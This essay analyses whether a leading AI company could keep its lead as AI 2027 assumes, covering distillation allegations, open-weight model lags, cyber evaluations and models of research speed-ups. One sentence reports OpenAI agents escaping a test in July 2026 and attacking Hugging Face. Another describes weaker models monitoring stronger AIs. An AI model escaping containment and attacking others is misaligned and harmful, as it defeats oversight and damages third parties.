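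The first of these were weaker than o1, and Google didn't pass o1 on Epoch's index until the end of March 2025. Being near OpenAI doesn't seem to have helped much. Two Chinese companies released previews first, while xAI and Anthropic, whose staff mix with OpenAI's in the San Francisco Bay Area, came last. Some companies may have done the work well before release, but the release dates give little support to the idea that techniques spread mainly through parties.

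DeepSeek was also well prepared, because in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1.

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, including for distillation, and published a paper describing the training. It had first built a model called R1-Zero by giving the base version of its V3 model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarding correct answers in the right format. It gave R1-Zero no worked examples of reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples to make the reasoning readable, then trained the model further. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 per cent for o1.

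DeepSeek also reported that two more complicated methods, searching through a tree of possible solutions and scoring each step of the reasoning, had not worked for it. Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5, released at the same time, described a training method that used neither. Within a week, a team at Berkeley had reproduced the main effect of R1-Zero with a small model and a number game. The method seems to have been fairly easy for a capable team to find once it knew one existed.

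A comparison in the R1 paper shows why companies distil anyway. DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning directly to a mid-sized Qwen model, which then scored 47 per cent on the same competition. A model of that size trained on R1's answers scored about 73 per cent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

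Shortly after R1 appeared, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek was among the companies they had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A year later, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, Taipei Times (2026) reported. The News quoted OpenAI's more specific claims that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

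In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI stated in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek had run organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train both R1 and V3. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also said that the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's training costs left out the cost of the data it had taken. That number comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, which had already acknowledged that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

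DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said R1's base model had, however, learned from web pages that contain some AI-written text.

Both sides could be partly right. The R1-Zero experiment suggests that the central technique works without anyone else's reasoning to copy. But R1-Zero started from V3, and if DeepSeek had trained V3 on the outputs of American models, as the agencies allege, some of R1-Zero's ability may have come from those models. Outsiders can't separate the two contributions. The Berkeley result shows that reinforcement learning has an effect of its own, at least on a small task, so distillation is unlikely to explain everything.

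### The allegations of 2026

Most of the evidence about distillation comes from companies that say they are its victims. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million, and DeepSeek only about 150,000, or roughly 1 per cent. The Jiao Tong example is a reason not to dismiss even DeepSeek's share. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

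The agencies' advisory named these three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Caixin Global (2026), it alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3 followed before the end of July. If the allegation is correct, Moonshot used a competitor's new model to help train its own and released the result in less than eight weeks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also distilled from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

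By 30 September, OpenAI had said that a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning had been under way since July, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). It described related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, published by IBTimes UK, notes that this report relies on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it. Moonshot has denied that it develops its models through distillation.

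The accusers have the logs, so they probably know who sent the requests, but they can't easily tell how much the requests helped. They also have an interest in tighter rules against their competitors. Sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also explain the industry's progress. American companies disagree about distillation too. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter defending it as an essential technique and asking policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised access to data. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) quotes the investor Garry Tan, who went further and suggested "an American distillation regime".

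Distillation between American companies is more relevant to AI 2027, and at least one company has done it. OpenAI said that Elon Musk had admitted under cross-examination that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, so any others doing this have good reason not to disclose it.

### The leaks in AI 2027

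Most of the routes on Harms's and Culp's lists also appear in *AI 2027*, including the parties and shared houses of May 2027, but the scenario follows only the leaks to other countries. China learns the capabilities and design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its last spy that August. Russian spies also steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia gets little use out of them because it has no notable AGI project.

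AI 2027's remark about Russia makes its silence about OpenBrain's American rivals harder to defend. If a stolen idea is useful only to a company that can build on it, those rivals should benefit most. They have engineers who build similar systems and half of the world's AI compute, and some of their employees apparently live with OpenBrain's.

In AI 2027, the rivals could progress as fast as they do without any leaks. If they were about six months behind in January 2027, as they are in July, they spent the first half of 2027 making the progress that OpenBrain made in the second half of 2026, when OpenBrain's own AI made its algorithmic progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The rivals' AI was by then about as good as OpenBrain's had been, so it should have given them a similar speed-up. AI 2027 thus seems to assume that anything the rivals might have overheard helped them too little to shorten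 the lag.

OpenBrain's security measures might also spread its knowledge to other companies. From May, everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety. Some of them would know a good deal about Agent-2 or even Agent-3. A trailing company would have good reason to hire them, unless its own new security rules kept them out. AI 2027 does not mention where they go.

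Gatlen thought it inconsistent that DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not. AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's position to stolen weights and control of almost all of China's compute, but American rivals might stay close by other means. His point about scarce talent is weaker, because by June 2027 in the story most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully, though research would still slow by half without them. He allowed for this by applying the point mainly to the period before superintelligence.

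### What secrecy can stop

Rivals need access to a model to distill it, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself throughout the first half of 2027. The best OpenBrain models they can query are therefore versions of Agent-1. OpenBrain can also stop publishing, and it limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to a small group, so rivals are less likely to overhear details. This secrecy is a good reply to Harms, who was generalising from years when companies sold nearly everything they built.

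AI 2027's assumption of a single leading company is weaker after July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a model better than the typical OpenBrain employee. If rivals could learn from it as quickly as Moonshot allegedly learned from Fable 5, they would have much of its ability by September. They would still be behind OpenBrain, which would have Agent-4 by then, but by less than if they had worked alone.

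Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can restrict distillation without withholding the model. When it launched Fable 5, it secretly altered its answers to suspected distillers. Researchers objected that this could distort their work, and within days Anthropic apologised and promised to pass such requests openly to a weaker model (WinBuzzer, 2026). The security agencies nevertheless recommended covert changes of this kind in September, with notice only for legitimate researchers.

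Anthropic later said early evidence showed that distillers were collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. This is the only measured effect of closing a route that any of the companies has reported, but it is Anthropic's own estimate and covers only the distillation that Anthropic detects. The Information's sources also said that the restrictions pushed the Chinese labs towards OpenAI's models. If so, the labs continued distilling from a different company. One company's defences may do little for its lead if a competitor sells a model that is nearly as good. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the Senate that American companies have had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, and that they must weigh prevention against easy access for customers.

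Staff moves are harder to stop. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British staff to paid non-competes of up to a year. A Californian company can't easily do the same. But a departing researcher's knowledge goes out of date faster when AI does the research. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 10, someone who left a month ago has missed ten months of ordinary progress on algorithms. Their knowledge would still be valuable to a company six months behind.

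Secrecy does least to stop labs from rediscovering techniques on their own. Both breakthroughs behind Agent-3 build on published work that the scenario cites. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of text, and Meta researchers published a version of it in 2024. The other uses a lot of compute to get better answers from a model, then trains the model to give such answers directly, as Google DeepMind did for Go with AlphaGo. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that the leading companies have not adopted the first idea because its gains are too small to justify its drawbacks, and they expect this to change by about April 2027. OpenBrain's rivals could run the same experiments and find that the idea had become worth adopting.

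Rival labs might notice a technique later if nobody shows them that it works. If the Q* that Reuters described in 2023 was an ancestor of o1, OpenAI had the idea for about a year before DeepSeek's preview appeared. Once OpenAI had shown o1 publicly, other labs followed within two to five months. Secrecy before the release may therefore have helped OpenAI more than any measure it took afterward. Secrecy is harder for OpenBrain, because by October 2027 the public knows that it claims to have AGI and that Agent-4 exists.

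Real companies have also become more selective about whom they sell to. OpenAI is withdrawing its models from the coding tool Cursor, which now belongs to SpaceX, the owner of its competitor xAI. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. These restrictions mostly obstruct distillation, which Chinese companies allegedly depend on. They do not affect researchers who change jobs within California. As companies restrict access further, the remaining leaks may therefore help OpenBrain's American rivals more than DeepCent, the reverse of what happens in AI 2027.

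## Open-weight models close behind the frontier

Refusing to sell to competitors does less to protect a leading company when another company gives away a model that is nearly as good. Several companies, most of them now Chinese, do this by publishing their models' weights. How much these models limit a company like OpenBrain depends on how far they trail the frontier and whether their makers keep publishing weights.

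### What a download gives

Someone who pays to use Claude or GPT sends every request to the company's servers. The company can read the request, refuse it, raise the price, replace the model or close the account. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes what changes when people can download the weights. They can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for the computing. Nobody else can alter or discontinue their copy, so the developer can't improve its safeguards or withdraw it. The developer also can't monitor use or ban users, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

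Developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and code secret, so a user can run the model and train it further without knowing how to build its successor.

Open models put pressure on the leader's prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that anyone with servers can sell access to an open model, and competition among these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The leader can then charge a premium only for what its own model does better. Licences can weaken this effect. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some of the businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed.

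An open model also limits how far any competitor can fall behind, because a company with enough chips, as OpenBrain's American rivals have, can always run the best open model. A government can't delete weights that people have already copied. In the slowdown ending, the President closes the trailing companies' AGI projects, but he could restrict open models only by making it harder to get the chips to run them.

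### Alexander's argument

In April 2025, Scott Alexander, one of AI 2027's five authors, explained on his blog Astral Codex Ten why he thought open models would hardly matter. He said the opinions in the post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, were his own and not necessarily the team's.

He claims that the leading companies' AIs are a year or two ahead of the best open ones. He considered this already true in April 2025, so the scenario only had to assume that the gap would last. He also assumes that the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two. When the leaders' AIs surpass human level, the open ones are therefore only somewhat better than the best AIs of spring 2025, and they can't act as a check on the superintelligence that follows.

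Alexander adds that open models might fall even further behind once AI is good at cyberwarfare. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek will then face more pressure to stop releasing models until they are sure that nobody can trick the models into hacking, which might be hard to guarantee.

The main argument compares the open models' lag with the length of the intelligence explosion. If the two are equal, open models are only starting the explosion when the leader finishes it, but with a four-month lag and a year-long explosion, they are well into it by then. The year-or-two lag also fits poorly with AI 2027, where an open-weight model matches or exceeds Agent-0 in early 2026, only months after OpenBrain put it on the market.

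### How long the lag is

Alexander's figure fits the GPT-4 era. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, Meta's open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* But the lag was already shorter when Alexander wrote. DeepSeek had released R1 four months after o1-preview, although R1 did not fully catch up.

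Epoch AI found that open models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In May 2026, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found an average lag of four months for the year so far. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. They counted the time since then as the lag for that day.

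To decide what counts as significantly better, Edwards and Emberson repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark scores and refitted the index to each sample. They count an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits.

This test is generous to open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the two would probably count as tied under the test. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

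The table gives scores from the May 2026 version of the index, which differ slightly from the September ones.

| Model | Company | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | closed | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | closed | 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April 2026 | closed | 156.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | closed | 155.1 |
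| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | open | 151.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April 2026 | open | 149.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | open | 146.5 |

Even Meta's model, the lowest of the four closed ones, was 3.5 points ahead of the best open model, or about three months.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The lag is shorter on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, where GLM-5.2 scored 51 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated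 that this matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 led the index with 60.

AISI tested only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

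These estimates range from just over three months to eight, so Alexander's premise of a year or two looks wrong for released models.

### Reasons to think the real lag is longer

Some evidence suggests that makers of open models train towards public benchmarks more than other developers do. *How far behind are open models*, written in 2026 by the people who run WeirdML, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For every 5 per cent step in the score, it counts how many months after the first closed model the first open model reached that score. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. The lag was shortest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since.

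The longer figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one of the private sets, which could have raised its models' scores. The WeirdML team nevertheless speculates that open models are even further behind in real work, because closed labs have more customers to learn from.

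CAISI's results show a similar pattern in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Tuning by open labs can't explain all of the difference between the two tests, because Opus 4.8, a closed model, beat GPT-5.5 on the public test and trailed it by 17 points on the private one.

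Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, shows how much the lag depends on the skill. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 per cent on the ExploitBench hacking test, against an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models, The Decoder reported. On the 32-step network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. GPT-5.5 had come out less than three months earlier, so K3 was close behind in what it could do, but much further behind in how reliably it could do it.

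Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap with closed models has never been smaller. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, disagrees about the trend. It thinks the gap moves in cycles, in which one lab jumps ahead and others then work out what it did. It calculates that in each generation, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. That is a reason to expect open models to match breakthroughs sooner, but it is weaker evidence about how far they will trail the leader's newest model, since the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

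The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. American companies block many cyber requests in the models they sell, so a company that trained on their answers would struggle to collect good examples of attacks. If so, open models could fall behind in everything, as K3 did in hacking, once OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself.

Open weights also don't come with the chips to run them, so a university with Agent-3's weights could run only a tiny fraction of OpenBrain's 200,000 copies. Lower running costs make up for some of this. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. A cheap model helps less with the experiments that limit OpenBrain's research, because anyone training a new model needs many chips. Epoch estimates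 that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10^25 FLOP and that GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, took nearly seven times as much, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

Customers' choices are some evidence that open models' abilities are not mostly a product of tuning to tests. The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models and says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open models over the next year.

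Despite their models' popularity, open-weight developers earn much less than the leading companies. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned billions. Revenue helps pay for training, so a company that gives its model away may struggle to keep up when training costs rise. Open models also take some revenue from the leaders, as Revolut's savings show.

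### Whether four months would be a check

If open-weight models stay four months behind the frontier and AI progress becomes ten times as fast as it is now, that lag will equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. This is more than the year or two Alexander assumed, so his conclusion can hold even though his premise is wrong. But that requires open developers to stay four months behind while their own AI is also speeding up their research.

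Epoch also measures the lag from a model's release date, and OpenBrain releases little in 2027. An open model four months behind would match July's Agent-3-mini in November, a month after the committee votes on Agent-4, and would be a weak check on that stronger system.

A shorter lag would still make a large difference to everyone else. With a lag of a year or two, the public would get open weights as good as Agent-3-mini in mid-2028 at the earliest. With a lag of four months, anyone with enough chips, including OpenBrain's rivals and people planning attacks, could run such a model before the end of 2027. OpenBrain would also have only a few months to charge a premium for Agent-3-mini.

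An open model can also be useful against a stronger AI. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself because it couldn't get access to a capable enough closed one. This is only one case, and the attackers were far from superintelligent.

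Alexander describes another use for weaker models. In the ending where humans survive, companies use AIs that are too dumb to plot, such as GPT-4, to read the reasoning and messages of stronger ones. An outside inspector could do the same with an open model instead of trusting a monitor supplied by OpenBrain, though OpenBrain would still have to hand over the messages.

### Open releases since AI became good at hacking

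Alexander's forecast of pressure on open models began to come true in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Within days, people argued that an equally capable open model would arrive before the world had secured its software. Lambert objected in his newsletter and podcast, *Interconnects*, that they were basing one broad policy on many unknowns, and that the policy could itself weaken cybersecurity.

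Meta had already moved away from open models. Its Llama series was the best-known open family before Chinese companies took the lead, but Meta sells Muse Spark only through an interface. Muse Spark came out on 8 April, the same week as the Mythos announcement, so Meta is very unlikely to have withheld its weights in response. Meta has not given up open weights entirely, since its Muse Glimmer is open-weight.

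Chinese companies kept publishing model weights through the summer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help develop working exploits. AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks either. Moonshot then released the weights rather than waiting until nobody could misuse the model. On 17 July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, had called for encouraging open source, but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

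In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it had removed hacking material from the training data and did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures. It still did better than the previous model, so the filtering slowed the increase in hacking ability but did not reverse it. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified these figures when the company announced them.

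Tencent also cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most downloaded open family, withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Epoch's table lists Alibaba's 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, as available only through an interface too, so withholding Qwen4-Max may not be a retreat.

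American critics of open weights include Guillaume Princen of Anthropic, who said that they carry "more risk by definition". Anthropic competes with these models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. In November, the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* answered such critics and called government restriction the greater risk. Under a Manhattan Institute proposal, labs that want legal protection to cooperate on security would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent tests.

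So far, the pressure has changed what open models can do more than whether companies release them. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro keeps its general coding skills, which matter more than hacking for speeding up AI research. The Chinese draft rule could have a larger effect, because it may also restrict the overseas use of language models that the government considers "world-leading". A company that is behind gains users by giving its model away, but one that has caught up has more to lose. The rule might also stop a company that has caught up from publishing its weights abroad.

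## Whether a small lead grows once AI does the research

Most of the leads described so far lasted a few months, in years when people still did most of the research. Kokotajlo and colleagues can accept all of these measurements, because their main defence is that a lead of a few months would be enough. A few weeks after *AI 2027* was published, the AI Futures Project replied to critics, including Max Harms, by pointing out that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months. It also expected an intelligence explosion so rapid that "even a small calendar lead" would leave rivals with far less capable AI.

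A given lead in time becomes a bigger capability gap whenever progress speeds up. For the lead itself to lengthen, so that a company three months behind in January is six months behind by summer, the leader also needs an advantage that its rivals can't get by waiting, such as more chips. The calendar lead determines roughly how long the leader could stop before a rival caught up, while the capability gap determines how much stronger the leader is until then.

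### Three months at fifty times the speed

A very simple model shows the difference between the two claims. It is not part of AI 2027 and leaves out most of what matters in a real industry.

Let R be all the research a company has done on its algorithms, counted in months of ordinary human work. Suppose every company follows the same rule:

dR/dt = f(R)

Here f(R) is the AI R&D progress multiplier of a company that has accumulated R. The multiplier starts at 1 and rises with R, because better algorithms make better AI researchers. All the companies have the same chips, and none of them copies another.

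The rule does not depend on the date, so a follower that starts L months behind repeats the leader's history exactly, L months later. The calendar lead stays at L months however steeply f rises. The gap in R is whatever the leader has added in the last L months:

gap = R(t) − R(t − L) ≤ L × f(R(t))

The gap, measured in months of ordinary research, is at most the length of the lead times the leader's current research multiplier, because the multiplier was never higher during those months than it is now. With a lead of three months, the gap is at most 3 months of ordinary research at a multiplier of 1, 30 months at 10, 75 months at 25 and 150 months (twelve and a half years) at 50.

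The gap stays below this limit while the multiplier is rising, because the leader worked at lower speeds for part of the three months. The table shows the gap in months of ordinary research, assuming each multiplier in AI 2027 holds until the scenario gives the next one.

| Calendar lead | Human research only | End of June 2027 | End of September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 10 | 50 |
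| 3 months | 3 | 18 | 85 |
| 6 months | 6 | 28 | 103 |
| 9 months | 9 | 33 | 113 |

By the end of September 2027, a company one month behind is further behind in research than a company nine months behind was in June. A nine-month lead puts a company nine times as far ahead in research as a one-month lead when people do the research, but only a little over twice as far ahead in September 2027.

The authors' defence therefore does not depend on their range of 3 to 9 months. Even if Harms is right that the rivals would be less than two months behind, OpenBrain could still be about six years of ordinary research ahead. Lifland made a similar point in his AXRP interview, saying that being two months ahead during a fast takeoff is "a very wide range".

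*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates of how quickly better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability. Most of those for leading models lie between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. At these rates, a lead of three ordinary months lets a company get 1.3 to 1.8 times as much out of the same chips, and a lead of 30 ordinary months would let it get 16 to about 300 times as much.

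### Lifland's correction

Those last figures are too high, because they assume that a month of ordinary research achieves as much in 2027 as it did in 2025. In the same interview, Lifland said that the AI Futures Project had made this mistake in the timelines model it published with AI 2027. The model assumed that if AI doubled a company's research speed, the company's software would improve twice as fast as before. But the multiplier compares a company that uses AI with the same company without it, at the same moment. As the easy discoveries run out, progress without AI would slow, so a multiplier of 2 would double a slower rate. Lifland said that multipliers at different dates therefore can't be compared, and that near the limits of what algorithms can do, even an AI with a multiplier of a million would make very little progress.

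He thought the takeoff forecast, which covers the period from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, had avoided the error. For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would need and divided that by the multiplier at that stage. Recalling the numbers only roughly, he said a step that would take people three years would take three fifths of a year at a multiplier of 5.

The group's newer model deals with diminishing returns directly, and Lifland described its simplest form. A company's research effort adds to its research stock. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency, meaning what a company gets out of a given amount of compute, requires β factors of ten in the stock. Each tenfold gain in efficiency also improves the AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run), which raises research effort by M factors of ten. Putting these together gives

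dR/dt = c × R^(M/β)

where c is a constant. Software efficiency improves faster and faster if M is greater than β, which is Lifland's condition for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

The same condition determines how a fixed lead in time affects the gap in efficiency. The right-hand side of the equation still depends only on R, so the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time. But efficiency now depends on powers of R, so the efficiency gap depends on the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's. That ratio grows if M is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and shrinks towards 1 if M is smaller.

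If the lead is three months and M is twice β, the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. No real process could do that, but the formula still shows how the gap grows beforehand. A year before that date, the leader has 1.25 times the follower's stock. Three months before, it has twice as much, and one month before, four times. If M is instead half of β, the leader has about 1.8 times the follower's stock after its first year and 1.1 times after five years. A small lead therefore becomes an ever larger gap in efficiency only if software research can sustain an explosion.

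Even then, the leader's large advantage would be temporary. AI 2027 itself expects progress to run into diminishing returns and physical limits, and in the simple model, a company three months behind reaches the same limits three months later. How much the lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it before the other company catches up.

### More chips for the leader

If the leader has more chips than the follower, its calendar lead grows. Suppose the extra chips make the leader k times as fast as the follower at every level of R. Progress that takes the leader T months then takes the follower kT months, so the lead grows by (k − 1)T months.

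AI 2027 dates the superhuman coder to March 2027 and superintelligence to December, nine months later. If the leader were twice as fast as its rival throughout, a three-month lead would grow to twelve months. But twice the chips would probably not double its speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) assumes that a company needs four times the compute to double its research speed. On that assumption, twice the chips make the leader about 1.4 times as fast, and the lead grows from three months to just under seven.

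A better model can also pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their analysis, with capabilities raising revenue, which buys compute, which raises capabilities again. They say it is already happening. A lead in calendar time could grow this way without government help. The loop works slowly, though, and OpenBrain gives up some of the revenue by keeping its best models private.

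### Copying by the follower

Copying works against the leader. To include it, add a term to the follower's rule:

dR_F/dt = f(R_F) + δ × (R_L − R_F)

Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap by learning the leader's techniques, by whatever route they spread. The follower has more to learn when the gap is larger.

Gan, an economist, includes copying in a model of a race between the United States and China. In his example, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind and closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month by copying, which at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. Gan took several of these values from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, and he calls the result illustrative.

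His equations can also show what happens if neither side pauses. The gap in capabilities grows from about 6 per cent of the distance between the two milestones at the start to about 64 per cent when the leader reaches the second milestone. But the calendar lead is then only about five months, slightly shorter than at the start. The authors' defence can therefore hold in a model where the stronger claim fails.

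Gan also considers what happens if the leader stops. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it gains less from copying as it gets closer and its own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months, which is probably the better guide for a well-equipped American rival.

In AI 2027, rivals would have to copy very quickly to stop the gap from growing. At the end of June 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 10. A rival six months behind has AI like OpenBrain's in January, with a multiplier of 3. The rival is 28 months of ordinary research behind, and that gap grows by 7 months every month, so it would have to copy a quarter of the gap each month to keep it constant. Gan's 11 per cent would not be enough. Real companies released reasoning models two to five and a half months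 after o1-preview. That may be about the required speed, but they had a public model to study, and OpenBrain's rivals have never seen Agent-3.

### Ceilings and bottlenecks

The gap can also stop growing because the leader runs out of things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that then stall. In their example, training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, the whole becomes at most twice as efficient. A leader that made this improvement before anyone else had started would be ahead by a factor of two, and the follower could later make the same gain.

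Automated coding may have a ceiling of this kind. Lifland said that in the AI Futures Project's newer model, unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only perhaps 15 times, because the company would still have the same chips and the same research taste, meaning its judgement about what to try. Close to that ceiling, a follower with a somewhat weaker coder would get nearly the same speed-up as the leader. To pull away, a company would have to lead in research taste, which has been hard to measure.

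Steve Newman, another critic to whom the AI Futures Project replied, called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. The scenario compresses about a hundred years of human research into roughly one, so nearly every part of the work has to speed up by a similar amount, and Newman thought at least one part would not.

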